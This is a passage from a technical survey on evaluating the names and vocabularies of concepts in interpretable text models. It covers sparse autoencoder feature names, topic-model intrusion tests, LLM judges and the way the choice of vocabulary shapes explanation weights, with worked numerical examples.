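- **"Authentic food"** means traditional recipes to one reader and home cooking to another, so two people may give the same review different values.
- **"Comments on some aspect of the visit"** is clear but true of every review, so no review could show that the name is wrong.
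- **"Complains about slow service"** is clear and specific. But if it names a sparse autoencoder feature, the feature may really respond to the word "minutes", as in "ten minutes from the beach".

Checking whether annotators agree can reveal the problem with the name "authentic food". Counting the texts that a name wrongly fits shows whether it is too broad. Catching the mistake about "minutes" requires someone to use the name to predict where the feature is active.

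### Apple among the animals

Before naming a group of texts or words, it makes sense to check that its members have something in common. Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2009), in *Reading Tea Leaves*, designed such a check for topic models, which find groups of words that tend to occur in the same documents. The test is called word intrusion:

1. A program takes the five most probable words of a topic.
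2. It adds an intruder, a word that is improbable in this topic but common in another.
3. It shuffles the six words, and eight people each pick the one that doesn't belong.

Model precision is the share of people who pick the intruder, the word that doesn't belong to the topic. In "dog, cat, horse, apple, pig, cow", nearly everyone picks "apple". People who guess are right one time in six. One topic from *New York Times* articles contained "committee", "legislation", "proposal", "republican" and "taxis". Seven of the eight people chose "taxis", one of the topic's own words, so at most one found the real intruder.

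Chang and colleagues compared three kinds of topic model. People were worst at spotting the intruder in topics from the model that generally predicted unseen text best, so good predictions don't show that a model's word groups are easy to name. The researchers suspect that this model's topics were so closely related that the intruder often seemed to belong. The choice of intruder therefore matters. In a list of pasta dishes, "parking" is easier to spot than "paella".

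A second test, topic intrusion, checks the link between topics and documents. People see the start of an article and four topics, three of which the model considers prominent in it, and pick the one that doesn't belong. Each answer scores

log(share of the article that the model gives the true intruder / share it gives the chosen topic)

A correct answer scores 0. If someone picks a topic with a 20 percent share of the document when the intruder has 1 percent, the score is log(0.01 / 0.20), or about −3. The Wikipedia article on the Lindy Hop, a dance, scored well, while the article "Book" scored badly because it covers history, science and commerce.

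A developer could adapt both tests to concepts, for example by showing a review with three concepts that scored high and one that scored low. Word intrusion doesn't test a concept's name, though, because people can do the task without using the name.

### Giving people only the name

The simplest way to test whether people understand a name the same way is to give several of them only the name, have them mark the same texts, and calculate a chance-corrected agreement statistic such as kappa. They shouldn't see the texts that inspired the name, because they could then match new texts to those examples. Repeating the test with a full definition shows how much the name leaves out. When Labadie-Tamayo and colleagues added definitions to their adjectives, they found that the adjectives alone had left out a lot.

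*ProxAnn* (Hoyle, Boyd-Graber and colleagues, 2025) had people invent the names as well. Each person read seven documents and 15 keywords from one topic, wrote a label for it, and then rated from 1 to 5 how well seven other documents fitted that label. For groups based on Wikipedia's own categories, agreement between the raters (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.80. For topics that three programs had found, it was 0.55 to 0.71 on Wikipedia articles but only 0.31 to 0.37 on summaries of congressional bills.

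Labels that look alike can still apply to different texts. For a topic with the keywords "act", "consumer", "credit", "employee" and "card", the labels included "Labor Laws and Protections" and "Individual Protection Laws". A bill to limit credit card fees fits only the second. Some of the disagreement may also come from topics that have no clear theme and therefore no good label.

*Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) directly compares a language model's names for 15 categories of reasoning steps with names given by a person who hadn't seen the model's. Eight pairs matched exactly, six matched partly and one conflicted. The paper counts 14 of the 15 as agreement, which is generous, because one name in a partial match can be broader than the other.

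### Three authors and 98 students

The Text Bottleneck Model is one of the few text systems whose makers had people check both the concepts and their values. Three of the paper's authors checked each concept for five faults and settled disagreements by majority vote. They found 25 percent redundant, 15 percent leaky, 9 percent too difficult, 6 percent subjective and 1 percent irrelevant. Only subjectivity and difficulty have much to do with clarity, since a redundant or leaky concept can still have a good name. The ratings are also weak evidence of how strangers would understand the names, because the raters had designed the system. Concepts for lines of poetry had high rates of every fault except irrelevance, while the main fault in those for hate speech was redundancy.

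To check the values GPT-4 gave each concept, Ludan and colleagues had 98 students from a graduate AI course answer the concept questions for extra credit. The median share of answers identical to GPT-4's was 89 percent for restaurant reviews but only 55 percent for fake news.

"Fact Checking" was one of the concepts that lowered agreement on fake news, and nobody can measure it from the text alone. For example, one article in the fake-news data reports that the bank Wells Fargo's profits rose to $6 billion despite a scandal, but nothing in the article shows whether that is true. An annotator who has only the text must guess from its tone or from memory, and annotators will guess differently. A better question is "Does the article name a source for its figures?" Anyone can answer it from the text, but it measures something else, since a false article can name a source.

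The low agreement could come from unclear concepts or from GPT-4's mistakes. When the students had no clear majority, Ludan and colleagues recorded the answer as "uncertain", so GPT-4 could lose points on texts that the students disagreed about.

### Too broad, too narrow

For autoencoder features, the usual check is a detection test, which Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, describe as treating the name as a classifier. A language model receives the name and some passages, and predicts which of them activate the feature. In their main comparisons, the passages for each feature were 100 that activated it, spread evenly from weak to strong, and 100 that didn't. *Kronecker Factorization Improves Efficiency and Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives a common formula for the result:

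detection score = ½ (share of active texts judged active + share of inactive texts judged inactive)

Suppose a feature is active on 100 of 10,000 reviews, and all 100 are complaints about waiting for food. The test uses those 100 reviews and 100 others chosen at random. The numbers below are invented.

| Name | Active reviews it fits | Inactive reviews it fits | Precision | Recall | Detection score |
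|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| complains about a wait for food | 90 of 100 | 1 of 100 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.945 |
| complains about something | 100 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| complains about an hour's wait for pizza | 10 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.55 |

The broad name has perfect recall and lower precision, and the narrow name has the reverse. But the table makes the broad name look much better than it is, because half the test reviews are active and only 1 percent of the collection is. If p is the share of all texts that activate the feature, and f is the share of inactive texts that the name fits, then over the whole collection

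precision = recall × p / (recall × p + f × (1 − p))

The precision of "complains about something" is 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.297), or about 3 percent. A reader who sees that name in an explanation would expect the feature to be active on about 3,000 reviews where it is inactive. Even the good name has a precision of 48 percent, because it also fits 1 percent of the 9,900 reviews where the feature is inactive, or 99 reviews.

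The problem also occurs with real features. The *Kronecker* paper reports a detection score of 0.84 for a name that covers speech attribution, prepositional phrases and formal markers of context. Nearly every English passage contains a prepositional phrase, so a judge that applied the name literally would answer yes almost every time and score about 0.5. The language model presumably applied a narrower meaning.

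*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) tests the scores themselves. One test starts with a concept that matches a unit in the network perfectly, then marks random extra texts as positive until precision falls to 0.5 while recall stays at 1. A useful score should drop clearly. A second test removes correct labels instead. Most of the scores it examined failed at least one test. A score can fail when a feature is rare. If the feature is active on 1 percent of texts, doubling the positives lowers the detection score over the whole collection only from 1 to 0.995, but lowers F1 from 1 to 0.67.

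It also helps to use inactive texts that are harder to tell apart from the active ones. If the 100 inactive reviews were all complaints about noise or prices, the name "complains about something" would fit all of them and score 0.5. Paulo and colleagues say the choice of inactive passages still needs work.

### Ten minutes from the beach

A detection test can miss the mistake about "minutes" if most reviews containing that word are complaints about waiting. Fuzzing, another test that Paulo and colleagues use, checks the name against individual words. A program marks words in each passage, sometimes the ones that activate the feature and sometimes others, and the language model uses the name to judge whether the marks are right. If the program marks "minutes" in a complaint about a long wait, the name "complains about slow service" gives the model little reason to prefer that word to "waited"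 or "forever".

A name can also be too broad. If a feature responds to "minutes" only when a guest is waiting, the name "the word 'minutes'" will score well on fuzzing but worse on detection, because many other reviews contain the word. Paulo and colleagues therefore recommend using both tests.

Another approach is to write new texts. *FADE* (2025) scores a name in four ways. The clarity score measures whether a language model given only the name can write texts that activate the feature. For example, "We sat there forever before anyone brought us a menu" fits the name "complains about slow service" but doesn't contain the word "minutes". If the feature stays inactive, the name is wrong. Another score, purity, measures whether strong activations occur only on texts that fit the name. According to *Semantic Regexes* (2025), a judge rates how well each text fits as 0, 1 or 2, and the program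 drops the 1s before it calculates purity. This removes the borderline texts, where a vague name causes the most problems.

People can write test texts too. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini, 2026) presents a tool that shows snippets around the words that activate a feature and lets users test other texts. Five PhD students used it to study a classifier trained on AG News. Several asked to see whole articles because the snippets didn't always show what a feature meant. Testing a snippet on its own could also produce different activations, because words outside the snippet had affected the original ones. A name based on snippets may therefore leave out part of what the feature responds to.

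Some features are easier to name by their effects on a model's output than by the text that activates them. Paulo and colleagues found one that makes a language model write words associated with reputation, although the passages that activate it have no simple description. A name based on this effect is useful for steering a chatbot, but it would mislead in a concept vocabulary because the reader would take it as a description of the review.

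### Can a language model be the judge?

Checking thousands of names by hand is impractical, so most of these tests use a language model as the judge. Paulo and colleagues compared the tests' scores with human ratings of 81 names on a four-point scale. The rank correlation was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.59 for detection, and only 0.32 for a test that needs less computation, which measures the similarity between the embeddings of names and passages. Hoyle and colleagues report that the best language models were statistically indistinguishable from a human annotator. This result is encouraging for the Wikipedia topics, but matching a human annotator is a low standard for the bills, because people often disagreed with one another about them.

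More recent work shows that a name's score can depend heavily on how the test is run. van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, rescored the same features after changing one part of the procedure at a time. They measured stability with the intraclass correlation:

ICC = variance between features / (variance between features + variance within the same feature)

A value of 1 means each feature always gets the same score. They call values of 0.75 or more good and values below 0.5 poor. The table gives the results on features from two language models for detection, the most stable of their four tests.

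| What changed | Pythia-160M | Apertus-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Collection of texts | 0.15 | 0.41 |
| Random sample of texts | 0.18 | 0.07 |
| Language model that writes the name | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| Wording of the name | 0.82 | 0.93 |

A feature's score may legitimately vary a lot between collections, since the feature can behave differently on program code and on news. A new random sample from the same collection should make little difference, yet it changed the scores so much that the ten best features in one sample did not reliably overlap with the ten best in another. The average score over all features barely changed, so a researcher who reports only averages won't notice this instability.

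Averaging each feature's score over several samples should make it more reliable. A developer would need about 14 samples to reach a reliability of 0.75 for the Pythia features and about 40 for the Apertus ones, according to the standard formula for the reliability of an average. Many studies use far less evidence. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) follows good practice by fixing each name in advance, but it tests each name on four active and four inactive passages. A judge that guesses at random would get at least six of the eight right about 14 percent of the time.

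Fuzzing, which agreed best with people in the earlier study, was unreliable in this one. Its scores had an ICC of only 0.24 and 0.27 when a name was reworded without changing its meaning. The two studies used different models and samples, so it isn't clear which result a developer should expect.

Judges may also disagree with each other. *Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models* (2025) had several language models rate how plausibly concepts explained a classifier's predictions. Their agreement, measured by Kendall's W from 0 (none) to 1 (complete), was 0.90 on the Jigsaw dataset but only 0.225 on AG News. Ratings from a single model on AG News would therefore have depended largely on which model was used.

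The instructions given to the judging model also affect what the score measures. In *SAEVerbalizer* (2026), a language model compares each new name with a reference name and answers yes if the two are synonyms, overlap strongly or are directly associated, or if one includes the other. Under that rule, "complains about something" matches "complains about a wait for food". The score can therefore show that a name is about the right subject, but not that it is specific enough.

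### Healthcare or medical research?

Even a name that passes all these tests can lead a reader to the wrong conclusion. Hoyle and colleagues describe researchers who want to know whether donations change what politicians talk about. In the speeches, a program finds a topic that a reader could plausibly call either "healthcare" or "medical research". Most of the speeches may fit both names, but a rise in the topic after a drug company's donation means something different under each name.

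Social scientists discuss this problem as construct validity, meaning whether a measurement captures the idea it is supposed to represent. The psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl set it out in 1955. In 1959, Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed checking it by testing whether a measure correlates strongly with other measures of the same thing and weakly with measures of different things.

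Whether a concept's name is correct depends partly on what the reader wants to learn from it. Suppose a restaurant owner uses the concept "complains about slow service" to find out which branches are slow. The concept's values should then rise with the waiting times in the branches' records. If they have a correlation of 0.2 with those times and 0.6 with complaints about noise, the concept may mostly identify guests who like to complain. Annotators could still agree perfectly on which reviews contain the complaint, so the concept would describe the reviews well even though it measured the service poorly.

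### Thirty-two concepts in 46 seconds

Good names are of little use if there are too many to check. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) tested this with 125 participants, using photographs. One group saw a list of concepts and marked which ones were present in a photograph. A program then added up the concepts' weights for each of four scene types, and the participants guessed which type the model had predicted. Another group saw example photographs instead of concepts.

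| Explanation | Share of present concepts that people found | Median time per photograph | Correct guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 17.4 seconds | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 27.5 seconds | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 46.2 seconds | 63.6% |
| Example photographs | – | 11.6 seconds | 60.0% |

With more concepts, people spent longer on each photograph but less time on each concept, about 2.2 seconds per concept with 8 and 1.4 with 32. When they could choose an explanation's size and see how often it matched the model, 82 percent preferred 8, 16 or 32 concepts, and 6 percent preferred 64.

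Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that explanations should use no more than 32 concepts, a limit based mainly on the preferences people stated. They found no sharp change at 32, and people already missed more than a quarter of the concepts when there were only eight. Checking concepts may well be harder in a long text than in a photograph, because the reader can't take in the whole text at a glance.

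In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) used only six concepts and tested whether they help people make better decisions. In one study, 363 people judged whether emails were fraudulent, using concepts that leave room for interpretation, such as "time pressure" and "operational tone". In the other, 342 people told two species of sparrow apart, using concepts that are easy to see, such as "white throat". Each person saw ten items, and the model's prediction was right for eight of them. The table gives the percentage of items that people classified correctly.

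| Help from the model | Emails | Sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76 | 73 |
| Predicted label | 81 | 79 |
| Label and concepts | 83 | 82 |
| Label and concepts that people could change | 83 | 83 |

The concepts did not bring a statistically significant gain over the label alone in either study. But on emails that the model got wrong, people who saw the concepts but could not change them did better, classifying 68 percent correctly, compared with 55 percent for people who saw only the label.

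People's corrections also suggest that clear names are easier to check. For sparrows, people changed 33 percent of the wrong concept values and 5 percent of the right ones. For emails, they changed 22 percent of the wrong values and 9 percent of the right ones. Decisions about sparrows were correct more often when people changed something (88 percent) than when they changed nothing (79 percent), but for emails there was little difference (82 and 83 percent). Clarity may not be the only reason for these results, because most people know emails much better than sparrows, and the email task used text while the sparrow task used photographs.

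About a third of the people who could change the concepts never did. Excluding them raised accuracy on sparrows to 86 percent, significantly above the 79 percent for the label alone. People who correct a model may also be more careful in general, although Bogani and colleagues point out that excluding those who changed nothing made no difference for emails.

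## How far does the vocabulary determine the explanation?

A concept can have a clear name and correct values and still get a misleading weight, because every weight depends on what else is in the vocabulary. Suppose star ratings follow this rule:

stars = 2 + food + 2 · service + u

Here food is 1 if the review praises the food and 0 if it doesn't, service works the same way, and u is everything else that affects the rating, unrelated to either concept. In most collections, reviews that praise one also tend to praise the other:

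service = c + d · food + v

The slope d is the share of food-praising reviews that also praise the service, minus the same share among the other reviews. The constant is c, and v is the part of service that food doesn't predict. If a developer leaves service out of the vocabulary, substituting the second equation into the first gives

stars = (2 + 2c) + (1 + 2d) · food + (2v + u)

A regression on food alone therefore gives it a weight of 1 + 2d. Suppose 70 percent of the reviews that praise the food also praise the service, compared with 20 percent of the others. Then d is 0.5 and the weight of food doubles, from 1 to 2. Reviews that praise the food do average two stars more (4.4 against 2.4), so the new weight describes the data correctly. But one of those two stars comes from better service, so a reader who takes the weight as the value of good food would overestimate how much the food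 matters. If d were −0.5, food would get a weight of 0 and seem irrelevant, and with a lower d it would seem to reduce the rating.

Adding a concept can also change the weights. With the lasso, any division of the weight between "praises the food" and its duplicate, "calls the food tasty", did equally well. A ridge penalty, which many programs apply by default, instead adds up the squares of the weights. The penalty is 0.5 for weights of 0.5 and 0.5, compared with 1 for weights of 1 and 0, so ridge splits the weight evenly.

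A leaky concept takes weight from all the others. Let "overall satisfaction" equal the star rating plus an annotation error e that is unrelated to everything else. The best weights are then r for satisfaction, 1 − r for food and 2(1 − r) for service, where

r = Var(u) / (Var(u) + Var(e))

If the variance of u is nine times that of e, r is 0.9. The same reviews then produce these explanations:

| Vocabulary | Weight of food | Weight of service | Weight of the added concept |
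|---|---|---|---|
| food and service | 1 | 2 | – |
| food only | 2 | – | – |
| food, its duplicate and service | 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 |
| food, service and overall satisfaction | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.9 |

A concept that has no effect can also get a weight this way. To study such cases, *Navigating the Shortcut Maze* (2024) joined a review of a beer's palate (its feel in the mouth) to a review of its aroma, and varied how closely the two ratings agree. The label is the palate rating, so the aroma should have no effect. But if a vocabulary includes "praises the aroma" and nothing about the palate, that concept gets a weight whenever the ratings are correlated.

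Letting extra information bypass the concept list doesn't reliably make up for a missing concept. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) describes a test on artificial images of robots in which the list lacked foot shape. One type of model passes additional numbers to its predictor, and these contained the foot shape. But the predictor had been trained on only some types of robot and could not use the information for new types.

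### Four accounts of a click

The news site Upworthy randomly showed visitors different headlines for the same article and counted the clicks. Movva and colleagues used these experiments to compare HypotheSAEs with three other methods. The table lists the concepts from each method that significantly predicted which of two headlines got more clicks.

| Method | More clicks | Fewer clicks |
|---|---|---|
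| HypotheSAEs (15 concepts) | images, video, looking or seeing, embarrassment, surprise, unexpected actions, a woman's story, a man's story, superlatives, confronting offensive behaviour | politics, the environment, shared human responsibility, good deeds for a community, questions to the reader |
| NLParam (5) | surprise, a gender-specific context | inspiring transformations, puns, rhetorical questions |
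| HypoGeniC (3) | a personal story that invites curiosity, strong emotional language | a rhetorical question that may disengage the reader |
| BERTopic (1) | emotional reactions to short videos | none |

The HypotheSAEs list suggests that an editor should avoid politics and the environment, NLParam's suggests avoiding puns, and HypoGeniC's suggests telling a personal story. The absence of politics from HypoGeniC's list doesn't show that politics makes no difference, because HypoGeniC may never have proposed it.

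Some differences are only in how finely the methods divide the same subject. NLParam found that a gender-specific context goes with more clicks, while HypotheSAEs has separate concepts for stories about women and about men, both of which go with more clicks. Three of the methods also give similar results for questions, with separation scores of −0.12, −0.12 and −0.11. HypoGeniC's version is flawed, however, because an annotator who has to judge whether a question "may disengage the reader" is partly guessing the label.

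Random assignment means that the headlines, not the visitors, caused the differences in clicks. It doesn't show which part of a headline was responsible, because writers usually changed several things at once. If headlines about embarrassing situations also tend to promise a video, and the vocabulary doesn't include "video", some of the weight that belongs to "video" will go to embarrassment.

### What went wrong at dinner

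On Yelp reviews, the choice of method affects whether the explanation is mostly about praise or complaints. Ten of NLParam's eleven significant concepts, including generous portions and friendly staff, are associated with higher ratings. Ten of BERTopic's twelve are associated with lower ratings, and many of those ten concern a type of food, such as sushi, pizza or breakfast.

The two lists that predict best differ in how specific their concepts are. One of HypoGeniC's concepts, "disappointment with the overall dining experience", nearly restates a low rating. It explains 67 percent of the variation in ratings on its own, and reviews that express it average 2.42 stars lower than the rest. HypotheSAEs found a more specific concept, dishonest business practices. Reviews that mention it average 2.48 stars lower than the rest, but it explains only 17 percent of the variation because it is much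 less common. Food poisoning is rarer still and explains almost none of the variation.

The share of variation explained therefore favours the concept that is least informative to the owner. A guest who got food poisoning was presumably also disappointed with the dining experience. If both concepts are in the vocabulary, the general one will tend to absorb the weight of the specific one, as overall satisfaction did in the derivation. The guest's one-star review would then be explained mostly by disappointment.

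### "Oil companies"

Matthew Gentzkow and colleagues counted two- and three-word phrases in speeches from the US Congress and found that "oil companies" was more typical of Democrats. Movva and colleagues point out that the phrase doesn't show whether the speakers were praising or attacking oil companies. The corresponding concept from HypotheSAEs is "criticizes oil companies or oil industry practices". A reader of the phrase list has to infer the criticism from knowledge of American politics, and could easily guess wrong without it.

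Full sentences can still give very different impressions of the same speakers. In NLParam's concepts, a sign of a Democrat is emotional or dramatic language. In HypoGeniC's, it is an emphasis on government accountability, and in HypotheSAEs', it is criticism of the Iraq war, of tax breaks for the wealthy and of Republican leaders. One angry speech about the cost of the war could fit all three descriptions, but "Democrats are more emotional" and "Democrats criticised the war" are very different conclusions for a political scientist to publish.

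All four lists also leave out a likely cause, which is whether the speaker's party was in power. Republicans held the presidency and the majority in Congress at the time, so Democrats may have criticised the government partly because they were in opposition. Speeches from this one Congress can't separate the effect of party from the effect of being out of power.

### Comparing like with like

If a researcher knows about such a difference and has recorded it, the selection step can take it into account. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* gives the example of national parks, which came up as a sign of a speaker's party because public land is unevenly distributed across the states. The recorded difference, here the state, is called a covariate. The paper adapts HypotheSAEs in two ways.

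The first approach is to compare texts only within groups that share the same covariate. A program subtracts each group's average from every feature and from the label, then runs the lasso on what remains. It also gives small groups more weight so that large ones don't dominate. In the restaurant example, subtracting the averages for cheap and expensive restaurants would prevent "mentions the wine list" from getting credit just because expensive restaurants have higher ratings.

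This works badly if an effect changes direction between groups. Suppose that a long meal lowers the rating by one star at fast-food restaurants and raises it by one star at expensive ones. With equal numbers of both, the overall effect is 0 and the lasso drops the concept. The second method therefore adds the product of the feature and the covariate:

stars = a + b · long + g · expensive + h · (long × expensive)

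The effect of a long meal is b = −1 at fast-food restaurants and b + h = 1 at expensive ones, where h = 2. The effect differs between the two, so the program can find the concept even though its average effect is 0.

The paper tested both methods on summaries of congressional bills, with the differences planted in advance. In one test, ten topics distinguished two collections of bills, and all ten switched from one collection to the other in 2011. The F1 for recovering the planted differences was 0.36 for the ordinary lasso, 0.58 for the lasso with the products and 0.34 for the subtraction method. In another test, where the relevant group made up a small part of one collection, the subtraction method scored 0.53, compared with 0.23 for the ordinary lasso and 0.21 with the products. A researcher therefore has to choose a method to suit the kind of problem expected. The reversal was artificial,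 and the paper cites earlier work suggesting that reversals are rare in real data.

The paper also used the subtraction method on real transcripts of mathematics lessons to find out how teachers who handle students' mistakes well differ from those who don't. The covariate was how much of the lesson was spent managing behaviour. Without it, the list included giving orders to enforce compliance and having students collect items. Adding the covariate removed both and introduced new entries, including following up with individual students and having students explain concepts to each other. Another new entry, long discussions of units of weight, was less helpful because it sounds like the topic of a few lessons.

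For these lessons and the congressional speeches, two experts in each field rated the helpfulness of the concepts that appeared on only one of the two lists, on a scale from 1 to 5. The new concepts averaged 3.1 and the ones they replaced averaged 2.5. The experts' preference is plausible, but it rests on only five concepts from each method, because most entries on the two lists matched.

### The dog in the corn field

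In the comparisons so far, each method builds its own account of the texts. Ramaswamy and colleagues instead kept the model and the method of explanation fixed and changed only the collection of images that supplied the concepts. The model was a network that recognises types of scene, and they explained it by fitting a regression that predicts its answers from the objects people had labelled in each image. They did this once with the ADE20k collection and once with Pascal.

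| Scene | Top concepts with ADE20k | Top concepts with Pascal |
|---|---|---|
| hockey arena | grandstand, goal, ice rink, scoreboard | plaything, road |
| corn field | field, plant, sky, streetlight | tire, sky, dog, water, signboard |
| legislative chamber | seat, chair, pedestal, flag, witness stand | microphone, book, paper |

The network was the same in both columns, so the differences come entirely from the images and their labels. Dogs appear in 12 percent of the Pascal images but 0.5 percent of the ADE20k images, which may be why a dog helps explain a corn field in one column but not the other.

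Two other methods of explanation had the same problem. One names individual units inside the network, and 60 of 123 units got very different names from the two collections. For example, one unit was named "pool table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal. The other method represents each concept as a direction inside the network. For 32 concepts that appear in both collections, the directions from the two collections had an average cosine similarity below 0.1, so they were almost unrelated.

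Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend choosing a collection that resembles the model's training data. For text, a developer explaining a restaurant classifier shouldn't take concepts from film reviews. They also found that many concepts are harder for a network to learn than the scenes they are supposed to explain. For example, "bathroom" was easier to learn than "toilet", "shower" or "bathtub". This makes it doubtful that the network recognises the room by first recognising these objects.

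### Turnip and umbrella

*Learning Concise and Descriptive Attributes for Visual Recognition* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tested whether the names in a vocabulary matter for prediction by replacing them with nonsense. The task was to identify 200 species of birds from photographs. CLIP, an image-and-text model, scored how similar each photograph was to each concept, and a linear predictor chose the species from the scores. With 512 concepts, phrases of one to five random English words worked as well as descriptions of birds by GPT-3. Cutting the number to 256 lowered the accuracy of the random phrases only slightly, but with 64 it fell sharply.

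For example, suppose an embedding has two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and only x₁ matters for the label. The word "turnip" happens to point in the direction (1, 1) and "umbrella" in the direction (1, −1), so their scores are x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂. Adding half of each score gives x₁. The predictor is therefore perfect, and its explanation is that the label depends equally on turnips and umbrellas. With "turnip" alone, the predictor could not separate x₁ from x₂.

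The same holds for longer embeddings. If the vocabulary has as many sufficiently different words as the embedding has numbers, a linear predictor can recover everything in the embedding. *VLG-CBM* (2024) demonstrated this for concept layers with random weights, according to *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (De Santis, Tong and colleagues, 2026), which also cites work in which about half as many concepts were enough. Other image studies had similar results. In *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), learned concepts were only slightly more accurate than the same number of random directions. In *Waffling around for Performance* (2023), adding random words and characters to class names worked as well as adding GPT-written descriptions.

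Even when each prediction uses only a few concepts, random words can work well if class labels help determine which concepts are marked as present in an image. De Santis and colleagues tested a system that marks a concept as present only in images of the class it was written for. With random words as concepts, it came close to the accuracy of an ordinary network while using only one or two concepts per prediction. The system had marked "turnip" as present only in pictures of one species, so the word served as another name for that species. When the researchers had the system check every concept on every image, accuracy fell for both real and random words. In their own system, which checks concepts across classes, real concepts did better than random words when about three to five concepts accounted for 95 percent of a prediction. With ten or more, the advantage largely disappeared.

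None of these studies used text, but at least one text model, by Sun and colleagues, has a similar design. They set a concept's training score to 0 on every text outside the concept's class. If "turnip" were on the list for negative reviews, all positive reviews would get a 0 on it, and the concept layer could learn to use it as a sign of a negative review. Their lists are also long enough for random words to recover much of a typical sentence embedding. Deleting the concept "overpriced" mostly affected reviews that complained about prices, which is reassuring about that one concept. A test with random words would show how much of the model's accuracy depends on the other concepts' names.

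A vocabulary of yes-or-no questions should do much better on such a test. A language model will almost always answer no when asked whether a restaurant review mentions an umbrella, and a concept with the same value for every text can't help the predictor.

The closest control run on text is in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which kept parts of the autoencoder at or near their random starting values and trained the rest. One such version explained 79 percent of the variation in the language model's activations, compared with 85 percent for a fully trained one. Its features also got fluent names, such as "words expressing kindness and positive traits of individuals". A convincing name is therefore weak evidence that training discovered a concept the language model itself uses, though a feature with this name may well respond to kind words, because the other parts of the autoencoder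 did learn from text.

If people have annotated the true concept values, two further checks are possible. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* replaces the model's concept values with the true ones. This should make a predictor more accurate if it uses the concepts as named, and it did for three of the four image models. The fourth, Label-free CBM, became much less accurate, which suggests it had relied on something other than what the names describe. The second check, which *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* takes from earlier work, keeps only concepts known to be irrelevant to the label. If a model can still predict star ratings from "mentions parking" and "mentions the weather", the concept values must contain other information.

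### A shortcut with a name

A vocabulary can also reveal something that a different one would hide. In SNLI, the label depends on how two sentences are related, but the Text Bottleneck Model chose "Hypothesis Truthfulness", which is about only the second sentence, and "Premise Verification", which is about only the first. Ludan and colleagues recognised a flaw in the dataset that two research teams had documented in 2018. People had written the second sentences to fit a given label, and their wording often revealed it. For instance, they tended to use words such as "nobody" when writing a contradiction.

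If every concept on the list had instead compared the two sentences, such as "both sentences describe the same activity", the clues in the wording would still have been in the data, but the model could have used them only through concepts that happened to correlate with them. A reader would have seen a sensible list of comparisons and probably trusted it. Concepts that shouldn't matter are therefore worth including in a vocabulary, because a large weight on one of them suggests that the model is relying on something it shouldn't.

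### Can they all be right?

Different explanations of the same data don't have to contradict each other. For example, a food weight of 2 may measure how much higher ratings are when a review praises the food, while a weight of 1 measures the same difference among reviews with the same service. Both weights are correct, and readers go wrong only if they mistake one for the other.

Movva and colleagues' results support this view. They ran a regression on the Upworthy headlines with their own 15 concepts and five human-validated ones from an earlier study, and all 15 helped predict clicks. In the Congress data, 28 of 33 concepts from HypotheSAEs remained significant alongside 300 partisan phrases from a previous study. The new concepts therefore capture something the old ones miss. If their weights had dropped to zero, they would probably have been new names for the same patterns.

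The strength of this defence depends on what is being explained. A collection of texts can have many true descriptions. Two concept bottleneck models with different vocabularies can also both have correct explanations, because each computes its prediction from its own vocabulary. The two explanations of the hockey arena are harder to reconcile because they are supposed to describe the same existing network, which either relies on the ice rink or doesn't.

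Rerunning a method is the simplest way to find out how much of its vocabulary is arbitrary. When Ludan and colleagues built five vocabularies from the same restaurant reviews, most of them included food quality, service quality, ambiance, menu variety and the reviewer's expectations, and these concepts had large weights. This is more agreement than chance would produce, but GPT-4 wrote all five lists and may tend to suggest these concepts. Agreement between different methods, such as the three that found the effect of questions in headlines, is stronger evidence. The posterior that Feng and colleagues estimate provides a similar check within a single run, since it shows which concepts could replace each other.

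Testing on new texts can show that a concept was selected by luck, but not that a concept is missing. In the example at the start of this section, food will have a weight of about 2 in any new sample from the same source. The error appears when good food no longer comes with good service, for instance in reviews of takeaway orders. Edited reviews like those in CEBaB separate the two deliberately. If an editor changes only the food from bad to good, the rating rises by one star, but the model without service predicts a rise of two.
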